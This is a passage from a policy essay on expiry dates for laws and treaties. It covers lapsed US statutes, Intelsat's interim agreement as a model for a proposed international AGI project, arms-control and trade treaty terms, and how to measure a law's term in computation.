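After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials worried that terrorists might steal dangerous chemicals or blow up the plants that held them. From 2007 the federal government required high-risk plants to assess their security and meet certain standards. Congress gave these rules a short term and extended them repeatedly. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend them for another two years. With days left, the Senate could pass the extension in time only by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, and the rules lapsed on 28 July.

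Government inspectors lost the power to enter about 3,200 sites or enforce their security plans, and companies could no longer check workers against the federal terrorist watch list through the programme. Two years later Congress had not revived it. Many companies presumably kept the fences and cameras they had already paid for, so security did not fall back to its pre-2007 level. How much it declined is hard to know, partly because the inspections that would have revealed it had stopped.

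Paul also played a central part in the second case. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyber attacks with each other and with the government. Its first term, ten years long, ended on 30 September 2025. The government shut down the next day in a budget dispute, and the act stayed lapsed until a funding law revived it in mid-November. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) records a second lapse since then.

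The White House wants a long renewal. So do banks, utilities and other industries, which have asked Congress to extend the protections to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). He has accused the federal cybersecurity agency of helping to censor Americans online. Meanwhile, Congress has kept the act in force by attaching extensions to short-term funding bills. The bill passed in September 2026 moved the act's expiry date to 11 December.

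The harm from these lapses is easier to predict than to measure. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) repeats warnings from industry and officials that a lapse could discourage companies from sharing what they know about attacks, and quotes a security firm executive who calls short renewals counterproductive. That is plausible, because a company's lawyers have to approve a system for sharing data, and they may hesitate if the legal protection could end in ten weeks. But the people giving these warnings mostly want a long renewal, and the six-week lapse in 2025 was too short to show much.

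Both cases also show that more people can gain the power to block a renewal as its deadline approaches. If Senate leaders take up a renewal a year early, they can schedule several days of debate and use 60 votes to overcome a single opponent. In the last week before a recess they may not have those days, and then any senator can stop the bill. A drafter who wants fewer accidental lapses could therefore copy the Swiss practice of voting years ahead, or guarantee the renewal bill a vote by a certain date. A majority could still end the law by voting against renewal.

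### Export controls without an export law

A law can also expire while the government continues the same policy under another power. The Export Administration Act of 1979 allowed the United States to control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Congress could not agree on a replacement, partly because exporters and defence officials wanted different things, and the act expired several times, most recently in August 2001.

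President George W. Bush responded by declaring a national emergency, which let him keep the existing export rules in force under a separate law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. An emergency of this kind ends after a year unless the president continues it. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump continued this one every August until 2018, when Congress passed a new export law with no expiry date. The US government later used that law to control exports of advanced AI chips to China.

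Little changed for exporters during the 17 years without a statute. They applied to the same department for the same licences. The main weakness was enforcement, because the emergency law carried lighter penalties until Congress raised them in 2007. The change was larger for Congress. The deadline was meant to make legislators reconsider export policy, but the president could continue the policy alone by issuing a yearly notice. To stop him, Congress would have had to pass a law, probably with enough votes to override a veto.

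Something similar could happen to Section 702. On 6 June 2026, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to prepare for the lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service, they suggested that the administration draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. A president who replaced the section in this way might not be bound by the limits Congress had added at each renewal.

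Whoever drafts an expiring AI law would therefore need to consider the executive's other powers too. If the imagined licensing agency lapsed but a president could restore the licences by declaring an emergency, the policy would continue without the legislature's involvement and without any rights of appeal or reporting duties that the original law contained. This is a serious problem for MacAskill's proposal, because emergencies would be easy to declare when AI was causing very rapid change.

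### Expired authorisations that still receive money

The most common kind of expiry date in American law, the one on spending authorisations, has the weakest effect. Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. One law authorises an amount of spending, often for a few years, and a yearly appropriation then provides the money. Congress can keep appropriating money after the authorisation expires.

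Congress funds many programmes whose authorisations have expired. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) found 1,447 authorisations that had expired before the 2026 budget year, and could link 512 of them to 2026 appropriations worth $494 billion. Another 308 were due to expire during the year. The office's *Expired and expiring authorizations of appropriations* (2021) found 1,068 expired authorisations and $432 billion in linked appropriations, so the number of expired authorisations has since risen by about a third. About 44 per cent of those the office identified for 2022 had expired more than ten years before, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government.

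Both chambers of Congress have rules that can block money for a programme that has no current authorisation, but the Congressional Budget Office notes that the chambers have often waived or suspended these rules. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, calls such programmes zombies. One of its examples is a fund for presidential campaigns that holds over $400 million, although no candidate has used it since 2016.

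The nickname is a little unfair. Legislators still vote on the money every year, and the authorisations mostly guide how much to spend. The laws that created the agencies often have no expiry date, so an agency whose authorisation has run out remains legal. These figures are therefore a poor measure of how often Congress ignores true reauthorisation clauses, but they do show how little a deadline achieves when missing it changes almost nothing. Such a deadline gives nobody leverage, and the committees that should be reviewing the programmes can spend their time on something else.

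### How often agencies end without an expiry date

Judging the effect of an expiry date requires knowing how often institutions end without one. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made an early attempt to measure this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He listed 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 (85 per cent) still existed 50 years later. On average, about one agency in 300 closed each year.

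In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis studied federal agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 62 per cent had ended by 1997, a very different result from Kaufman's. Part of the difference arises because Kaufman studied agencies that had already survived to 1923, some of them more than a century old, whereas Lewis followed agencies from their creation and so included those that ended early. Lewis also found that agencies were more likely to end when political opponents of their creators came to power.

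In later work, Daniel Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination rises during its first years and then declines. If so, most of the agencies that politicians were inclined to close would already be gone by the time of a renewal vote after 20 years. The survivors would be those that legislators no longer think about or that have strong defenders. A forced decision may be most useful for these agencies, but the record in Texas, where most reviewed agencies continue, suggests that they are unlikely to be abolished.

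Comparing these rates with the renewal cases would give a misleading estimate of the effect of an expiry date, because legislators choose which laws to make temporary. They tend to add a date to a contested law as a concession to doubters, and contested laws are more likely to fail at renewal whatever their form. Surveillance powers, for example, have expiry dates because many members of Congress distrust them. A law on AI that most legislators wanted to keep permanently might therefore lapse less often than these cases suggest.

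Legislators seldom put an expiry date on the criminal code, property law or the courts, because a lapse would be intolerable. The laws that do expire are mostly ones the country can manage without for a while, so the mild consequences of past lapses are a poor guide to what would happen under a rule that covered every major law. Switzerland's federal taxes are an exception, but voters there decide on renewal well before the taxes expire. The cases in this section are also well known partly because something dramatic happened to them, while historians have written little about the hundreds of uneventful renewals.

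### Asking voters whether to start again

Fourteen American states apply a version of Jefferson's idea to their constitutions. Their constitutions require them to ask voters every 10, 16 or 20 years whether to call a convention that could propose a new constitution. Jefferson recommended something close to this in 1816, when he suggested that Virginia provide for revising its constitution every 19 or 20 years.

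Every 16 years, Michigan's voters decide whether to call a convention to revise the state's constitution, which is now 63 years old. They rejected one again on 3 November 2026, a result that *Constitutional convention fails, Money Out of Politics approved* (Arney, 2026) describes as a loud "no". *Michigan elections* (House, 2026) notes that voters have turned down the question repeatedly. They did so in 1978, 1994 and 2010. Voters also rejected conventions in New York in 2017, Alaska in 2022 and Rhode Island in 2024. The last state to hold a convention because of one of these scheduled votes was Rhode Island, whose voters approved it in 1984.

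The constitution continues unless a majority votes for a convention, so these are not strictly reauthorisation clauses. If voters had to renew the constitution, a refusal would leave the state without one, which is the interregnum Madison feared. The convention vote avoids that risk but gives the existing text a large advantage. A convention can usually propose changes to any part of the constitution, so someone who votes for one to change a single article puts all the others at risk. In Michigan, citizens can also propose single amendments by petition, which is a safer way to get the change they want.

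Decades of refusals could mean that people are content with their constitutions, that they fear what a convention might do, or that they have not thought much about the question. Jefferson would probably have accepted contentment as consent, but a lack of thought is closer to the silence that he refused to count as consent.

The counting rule can also decide the result. In Maryland in 2010, about 54 per cent of those who answered the question wanted a convention, but none was held. The state constitution requires a majority of everyone who votes in the election, so leaving the question blank had the same effect as voting no, and many people left it blank. Oklahoma's constitution calls for the question at least every 20 years, but the legislature has not put it to the voters since 1970.

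## Treaties with interim or fixed terms

A legislature can revive a lapsed law with an ordinary majority, but replacing a lapsed treaty requires the states concerned to negotiate a new one. States have still signed many temporary treaties. One of them, the 1964 agreement that created the satellite consortium Intelsat, is MacAskill's preferred model for an international project to build AGI.

### Intelsat's interim agreements

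In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites but was losing the wider space race to the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite system with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia formed Intelsat in 1964 to own the system, with COMSAT as its manager.

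Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Americans made the most international calls, and the estimate also counted long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States therefore started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Its share would fall as more countries joined, but the newcomers' combined share was capped so that the American share could never drop below 50.5 per cent.

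The United States could block any decision but could not settle the most important questions alone. The treaty text, published as the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 14 kinds of decision that also needed support from members with another 12.5 per cent of the votes. They included the type of satellite and the main budget items. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European votes. After 60 days without agreement, certain decisions needed only 8.5 per cent. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch or a contract but not block it for good.

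The members also committed themselves to replacing these rules. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, the United States had to convene a conference within three months of the report, and all members were to aim for new rules by 1 January 1970. If they missed that date, the interim agreement would stay in force until a definitive one replaced it, so the members had a duty to negotiate but the agreement had no true reauthorisation clause. A member could leave on three months' notice, but had to accept the American majority if it stayed.

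The Intelsat conference opened in February 1969. *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985) records the memories of the official who took over the American delegation that December. The delegation's first leader had hoped to finish in a single meeting, and President Nixon had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the talks took 27 months. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began, and most wanted an international organisation instead of one run by an American company. In 1970 Japan and Australia put together a compromise package that settled many of the disputes.

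The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973, three years late. No country could now cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system. COMSAT kept running the satellites under contract for six more years before Intelsat's own staff took over. The United States also stopped insisting on a single global system. Members could launch regional satellites after Intelsat had examined whether these would harm it economically, but its findings were not binding.

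### Why both sides accepted a promise to renegotiate

The European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was too far behind. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. All sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would give the Europeans a stronger bargaining position later. The promise of new talks let them join at once without accepting American control permanently. In the meantime they got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information.

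The United States knew that it would probably get worse terms when the interim agreement was renegotiated. It accepted this because it wanted a quick success in the space race and because the telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, which would mostly have served rich countries. The early decisions also mattered most to the American government, which wanted satellites that stay above one point on the Earth because these work with simpler ground stations and would suit developing countries. It could choose them while it had most of the votes. Its negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

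By 1969 the United States could have blocked any new agreement and kept its majority. But it needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them, and it needed radio frequencies, which were allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote. Washburn also thought that COMSAT's managers saw change as inevitable in an organisation that was growing so fast. He was proud of the result, but his recollection fits the outcome. COMSAT still had most of the work and the United States had by far the largest vote, so keeping the promise left them with much of their power.

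### How long a treaty should last

In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that states choose limited terms when they do not know how the gains from a treaty will be divided.

Suppose two countries expect a treaty to be worth 10 a year in total, but neither knows whether it will gain 12 or lose 2. Each would gain 5 a year on average, yet a cautious government might refuse a permanent treaty that might lose it 2 a year indefinitely. If the treaty ends after five years, the most either country can lose is 10. By then both countries know who is gaining, and the winner has to offer a fairer split because it would get nothing without a treaty. In Koremenos's model, the term should be longer if renegotiation is expensive, or if results vary so much from year to year that it takes longer to see who is gaining.

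Koremenos tested the theory in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), using a random sample of about 150 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Limited terms were more common where the parties had faced more uncertainty. The finding depends on a researcher's judgement of how uncertain governments were, often decades earlier, and a correlation cannot prove that uncertainty was their reason for limiting the terms. But the finding does make drafting habit a less likely explanation.

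Short terms can also discourage investment, a problem the economist Bård Harstad analyses in *Climate Contracts* (2012). In his model, countries agree on limits to their emissions, but each decides alone how much to invest in clean technology. A country that invests can cut emissions more cheaply, so the others will ask it for deeper cuts in the next round of talks. Suppose a clean power plant costs a country 8 and saves it 2 a year for five years. Under a five-year treaty, the country keeps the full saving of 10, so it builds the plant. Under a two-year treaty, it would save 4 before the other members demanded cuts that used up half of the remaining 6. It would keep only 7, less than the plant costs, so it does not build.

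In Harstad's model, countries therefore invest too little when a treaty is short or close to its end, and a short treaty can even lead to less investment than no treaty at all. Harstad finds that countries can solve this problem by signing a longer treaty with strict enough limits and renegotiating it before it expires. Intelsat's founders chose a simpler, partial solution, leaving the future votes open but requiring any definitive agreement to protect the money that members had already invested.

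### The draft treaty for an AGI project

In January 2026 MacAskill wrote a plain-English treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", as an appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He describes the essay as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and no member could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a system without the project's approval.

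The treaty would be an interim arrangement. Its members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. AGI would therefore bring the deadline forward only if it were developed before 2040. If it were developed in 2030, for example, the deadline would be 2035.

Five years may be too long for interim rules in the case that worries MacAskill most, where AI compresses a century of technological change into a decade. He and Moorhouse think this could happen, and the rules would then stay in force through the equivalent of 50 years of change after AGI. A shorter period would leave less time to negotiate, and Intelsat's members needed more than two years to agree about satellites.

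Someone also has to decide that AGI exists. The draft defines it as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. An expert committee would decide "if necessary" when a system has met this definition. Its members could argue for years about the word "essentially", since people will probably still do a few jobs better or more cheaply.

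The draft does not specify who would appoint the experts. It gives the United States 52 per cent of the equity, the other eight founders a combined 15 per cent, and the rest to other countries and companies. Votes follow equity, and most decisions need only a simple majority. Appointing the committee is not listed among the major decisions that need two-thirds, so on a literal reading the United States could choose the experts alone. It would have a motive to choose sceptical ones if it expected to lose influence under the definitive terms. The calendar limit would cap any delay, but if AGI arrived in 2030 and the committee never recognised it, the United States would still keep its majority for ten years after the talks should have ended. A committee appointed by the other founders would be safer for them, but they would have the opposite motive and might declare AGI too early.

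Even the two-thirds rule may protect the smaller members less than it appears to. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the equity but would get no votes. If they bought the full 23 per cent, only the other 77 per cent would carry votes. The American share, 52 per cent of the equity, would then hold 67.5 per cent of the votes, just enough for the United States to amend the treaty alone. MacAskill's summary of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, which would prevent this, but the treaty text omits this requirement.

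The draft's most important omission is a rule for what happens if the members cannot agree on the definitive arrangements it requires by the deadline. If the interim terms continued, as they did for Intelsat, the United States would keep its majority for as long as it refused to agree. If the treaty lapsed, so would the limits on training outside the project, and the country that could do best alone would have the least to fear. The drafters could choose a default that the strongest member likes less, such as an automatic cut in its votes to 40 per cent on the deadline. That would give it a reason to agree in time, as in bargaining over a domestic law.

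### Would a state with AGI renegotiate?

Koremenos's example depends on the winner getting nothing if the treaty ends. The United States was in roughly that position with Intelsat, because a global satellite system needed other countries to take part. A country that controlled AGI, however, might do very well without a treaty.

In 1964, everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, but a lead in AGI could widen during an intelligence explosion. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expects its dominance to grow. If it did make the trade, it would have more reason to break the agreement later.

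The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential to chipmakers. But this dependence would end if the United States built up its own industry or owned enough chips to develop AGI. Its allies would then have more leverage when signing the treaty than when renegotiating it, the reverse of what the Europeans expected in 1964. The allies would therefore do better to demand strong rights at the start than to accept weak ones in exchange for a promise to renegotiate.

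MacAskill's summary of the proposal includes two early protections that are not in the treaty text. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres with a kill switch. If it proved technically feasible, engineers would also encrypt the AI's weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require six of the nine founders. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has created AGI, and they would also strengthen the other founders' bargaining position in the talks. They would be hard to rely on, because the weights have to be in usable form while the system is running, and a government with soldiers at the data centre might be able to copy them or disable the switch.

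The treaty text allows the members to restrict the AI's instructions so that it is not loyal to any one country. An AGI that refused to help a government break the treaty would be a better safeguard than a switch, but developers cannot yet guarantee that an AI will behave this way.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks the plan would fail much earlier. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argues that Intelsat came from a period when the United States made concessions to its allies to lead the free world, and that the country will no longer do so. Governments also keep changing their minds about how important AI is. The European Union's AI Act began as technical legislation on a minor subject and nearly collapsed when AI became politically important. Leicht expects the same to happen to any treaty that governments negotiate before they understand the stakes, and would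 rather prepare narrow agreements for use in a crisis.

This is a strong objection to any plan that needs American agreement soon. But the point about changing minds partly supports interim terms, because a government that expects to think differently in five years has less to lose from a temporary commitment. MacAskill thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close, and offers the draft for use if opinion shifts suddenly.

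### A treaty with no end date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which MacAskill's project would require approval, and restrict research that makes AI more capable.

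The draft agreement has unlimited duration. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but the agreement would continue whatever the conference concluded. Amendments would need consensus in an executive council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. The restrictions are supposed to end one day, perhaps when researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over many years. No date or event would end them automatically, so either country could keep them in place by withholding its consent.

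A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still use sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such threats can fail. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue its nuclear programme and endured the sanctions that followed. MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause.

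The two drafts differ so much because they are meant to guard against different dangers. MacAskill's project would create AGI, so a bad permanent rule could lock in one country's control of it, whereas the MIRI agreement would prevent superintelligence, so a lapse could lead directly to the disaster it is meant to avert. For someone who shares MIRI's view of the risk, an expiry date makes sense only if renewal is nearly certain, and between two rivals it would not be. Each rival would also know that it could escape the restrictions and keep its chips by waiting for the deadline. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller would worry more about a research ban that either of two governments could prolong indefinitely.

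### Three deadlines since 1995

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted it to be permanent, but Italy, West Germany and others did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever without knowing how the treaty would work. They agreed on an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference was not given the option of ending the treaty. Its decision required a majority of the parties, so no single country could block an extension.

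In May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, as Koremenos's theory would predict. Over 25 years the parties had learned that few countries were secretly building weapons and that they gained from the treaty, so they no longer needed an exit. But the countries without nuclear weapons also gave up their best means of pressing the others to disarm. In return they got stronger reviews, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. That zone still does not exist, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. A series of fixed extensions would have preserved the pressure, but the treaty might have lapsed if a renewal had failed.

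New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011 for ten years, with the option of one extension of up to five. The two governments extended it in 2021, days before the deadline. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits on numbers. The treaty expired in February 2026. Its text allowed no further extension, so the two governments would have needed a new agreement even if both had wanted to continue.

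Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, reported an informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. When those six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits and that Washington, which wanted a better agreement that included China, had refused. A source told the newspaper that the two countries were not in talks and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

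China has little reason to help. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

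A permanent treaty might not have survived either. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had unlimited duration, and it collapsed after the United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew in 2019. To end that treaty, though, a government had to withdraw publicly and give its reasons, while New START ended because the two governments did not agree on a replacement.

The United States asked for a clause that would end the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), the trade pact that replaced NAFTA in 2020, after five years unless all three countries renewed it. Canada and Mexico objected that nobody would build factories under those terms. The three countries compromised on a 16-year term with a joint review after six years. If all three confirm at the review that they want to continue, the pact gets a new 16-year term. If any of them declines, they must hold a review every year,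 and they can still agree to renew the pact at any time before it expires.

The first review took place on 1 July 2026, and the United States declined to extend the pact. *US declines to extend North American trade deal* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the American government wants changes that would bring back manufacturing jobs and reduce its trade deficits. Mexico's economy minister said that his country was "in no rush". That was reasonable because the pact stays in force until 2036 (CBS News, *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*, 2026). Like Swiss voters with their taxes, the three governments can reject one proposal and still have years to work on another. New START's negotiators had no such period left after 2021, because the treaty's only extension was already running.

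The long notice limits the leverage a refusal creates, but the United States has other ways to apply pressure. Mendoza (2026), in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, reports that by November the United States was charging a 50 per cent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, although the pact was still in force. It can also leave the pact on six months' notice. A company planning a car plant in Ontario therefore has to consider these risks as well as the expiry date, which will matter more each year. A plant that opens in 2028 and needs ten years to pay for itself would still be two years short when the pact ends.

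## Measuring a law's term in computation

The negotiators who gave the USMCA a 16-year term could assume that each year would bring roughly as much change as the last. MacAskill's compute term is meant for a period when AI does most of a society's research, so change depends more on how much computation is used than on how many years pass.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold. They informally define AI research effort as the number of human researchers working remotely who could make the same contribution. They got the figure of 25 by multiplying the yearly growth in computing power available for running AI systems, about 2.5-fold, by the yearly growth in the work each unit of that computing power supports, about tenfold.

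If people now contributed 100 units of research a year and AI contributed one, then on these trends AI would contribute 25 units next year, and the total would rise only from 101 to 129. The year after, AI would contribute 625 units, and the total would be 733. There would be little extra change in the first year of a law passed now, and a great deal by its third.

The hardware for such a jump may be coming. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing power produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents using the most capable current models. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. That many agents could easily work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States, if there is enough work for them.

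The argument for measuring a law's term in computation is weak while people still do most of the research. If AI does a tenth of it today, 20 years' worth of AI computation represents only two years' worth of total research effort, and a law that expired at that point would end too early. Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, total research effort has to grow about 600-fold in a decade to produce a century's worth of technological progress. With steady growth, that decade would contain about 940 years' worth of research at the starting rate. A term meant to contain as much change as 20 ordinary years would therefore need to be well over 20 years' worth of today's computation.

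MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the most progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. The same compute term could therefore be too long for a law on software and too short for a law on clinical trials.

### Converting computation into years

Drafters can express a compute term as N years' worth of computation at the rate when the law passes. How long the law lasts then depends on growth. Let g be the factor by which yearly computation grows, so that g = 2 means it doubles every year. After t years, computers are working at gᵗ times their original rate. Adding up all the computation from the start to year T gives

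(gᵀ − 1) / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The law ends when this total reaches N, and solving for T gives

T = ln(1 + N ln g) / ln g

With no growth, the term is N years, and the formula doesn't apply because it would divide by zero. The table gives the length of the term at several growth rates, first for an allowance of 20 years' worth of computation, to match MacAskill's example of a 20-year calendar term, and then for 200 years' worth.

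| Yearly growth in computation | 20 years' worth lasts | 200 years' worth lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 200 years |
| 1.2-fold | 8.4 years | 19.9 years |
| 2.5-fold | 3.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 4.6-fold | 2.3 years | 3.8 years |

When computation use grows fast, a larger allowance extends a law's term only a little. If use grows 2.5-fold a year, an allowance ten times as large adds only about two and a half years. To make the law last ten years at that growth rate, drafters would have to allow about 10,400 years' worth of computation at the initial rate of use.

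The formula can also convert a calendar term into computation. If computation grows 2.5-fold a year, computers do about 105 years' worth of work at the starting rate during a law's five-year term. About 64 of those 105 fall in the fifth year, just before the renewal vote.

If legislators renew the law for another 20 years' worth of computation at the original rate, the second term will last only about nine months and the third about five, because computers will be working much faster by then. To avoid this, the clause could reset the allowance at each renewal to 20 years' worth at the current rate. Every term would then last 3.2 years for as long as growth stayed at 2.5-fold a year.

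### How fast computation is growing

The two fastest growth rates in the table come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. In its *Data Insights*, the group estimated on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. On 18 November it estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

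The two November figures differ because how well a chip runs an AI model depends on more than its arithmetic speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models. The lower figure is better for a drafter who wants to count operations, and the higher one for a drafter who cares about how much work agents can do.

Both figures are only proxies for computation performed. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Chips run below their peak, are sometimes idle, and may wait a long time for a building and a power supply. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the construction time for a very large data centre at about two years.

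Sales also grow at a different rate from the total stock of chips, which does the computing. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of new chips in 2025 was 2.7 times that of the year before, while the world's total stock tripled. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the total grew about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the 20-year allowance would last 2.7 years instead of 3.2. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, though Epoch AI cautions that the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

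Much of the growth depends on investors. Epoch AI's dashboard shows that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, so the rest of the 2.5-fold growth comes from higher spending. If spending levelled off and computation grew only 1.49-fold a year, the law would last five and a half years. A fall in technology shares could therefore keep an AI law in force for two more years without any legislator deciding to extend it.

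A statute would have to specify a number of operations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so that many running at their peak all year would perform about 10³⁰. A drafter might allow 2 × 10³¹ operations as 20 years' worth at that rate. If the chips actually ran at a third of their peak, the same number would be 60 years' worth. With capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, the law would then last 4.4 years instead of 3.2, so the threefold error would delay its expiry by only about 14 months.

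### Whose computation to count

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If the American share stayed the same, an American law would expire at about the same time whether its term was measured in national or world computation.

The choice matters more for a smaller country, where many of the AI systems people use may run in American data centres. A national count might barely rise while foreign systems transformed the country's banks and hospitals. A single new data centre could also make it jump. The largest known AI data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. If a company built one like it in a country that previously had the equivalent of 100,000, national computation would rise 16-fold, and an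 allowance meant to last a new law 20 years would run out in 15 months.

Measuring computation worldwide fits the reasoning behind compute terms better than measuring it nationally, because discoveries spread across borders. But American and Chinese companies would then largely determine when a law in Portugal came up for renewal.

### Training or use

Developers use computation to train AI models, and their customers use more to run them. Existing AI rules mostly count the computation used in training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, by Caputo (2025) of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains why that amount has become a poorer guide to what a model can do.

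For several years, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They could roughly forecast a model's performance from the computation and data used to train it. But the supply of good text is limited. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of it, at a time when leading models used around 15 trillion. Companies were also reportedly disappointed with their largest new models, and they turned to "reasoning" systems, which do more computation while answering. Such a system can become more capable without any increase in pretraining. Caputo warns that the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which counts computation used for training, may therefore not capture the source of new abilities.

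Pretraining continued, and Epoch AI's dashboard still shows the compute used to train leading language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. But the group's index of AI capabilities supports Caputo's main point. The best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

This problem is worse for a threshold that applies to a single model than for a compute term. A term that counts all AI computation, for training and for use, would still run down if developers moved their chips from one to the other. Counting both also fits the purpose of the clause, since a model changes society mostly when people run it. It would also avoid legal disputes over whether a model's practice on problems during training counts as training or use.

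A count of operations is harder for a company to inflate than a count of tokens, though tokens are closer to the work that AI systems produce. A company can multiply its tokens by making its chatbot wordier, and a token from a small model takes far less computation than one from a large model. A count of operations still includes plenty of trivial work, such as joke videos. Token use is also growing fast enough to shorten a law's term drastically. Jing (2026), in *Zettabyte urges new standard for quality AI compute*, reports that Google's AI systems went from about 9.7 trillion tokens a month to more than 3.2 quadrillion in two years, or about 18-fold growth a year. If that growth continued, a term set at 20 years' worth of tokens at the initial rate of use would last only 1.4 years. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, likewise finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing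 much faster than the capacity to supply them.

### How better algorithms outrun the count

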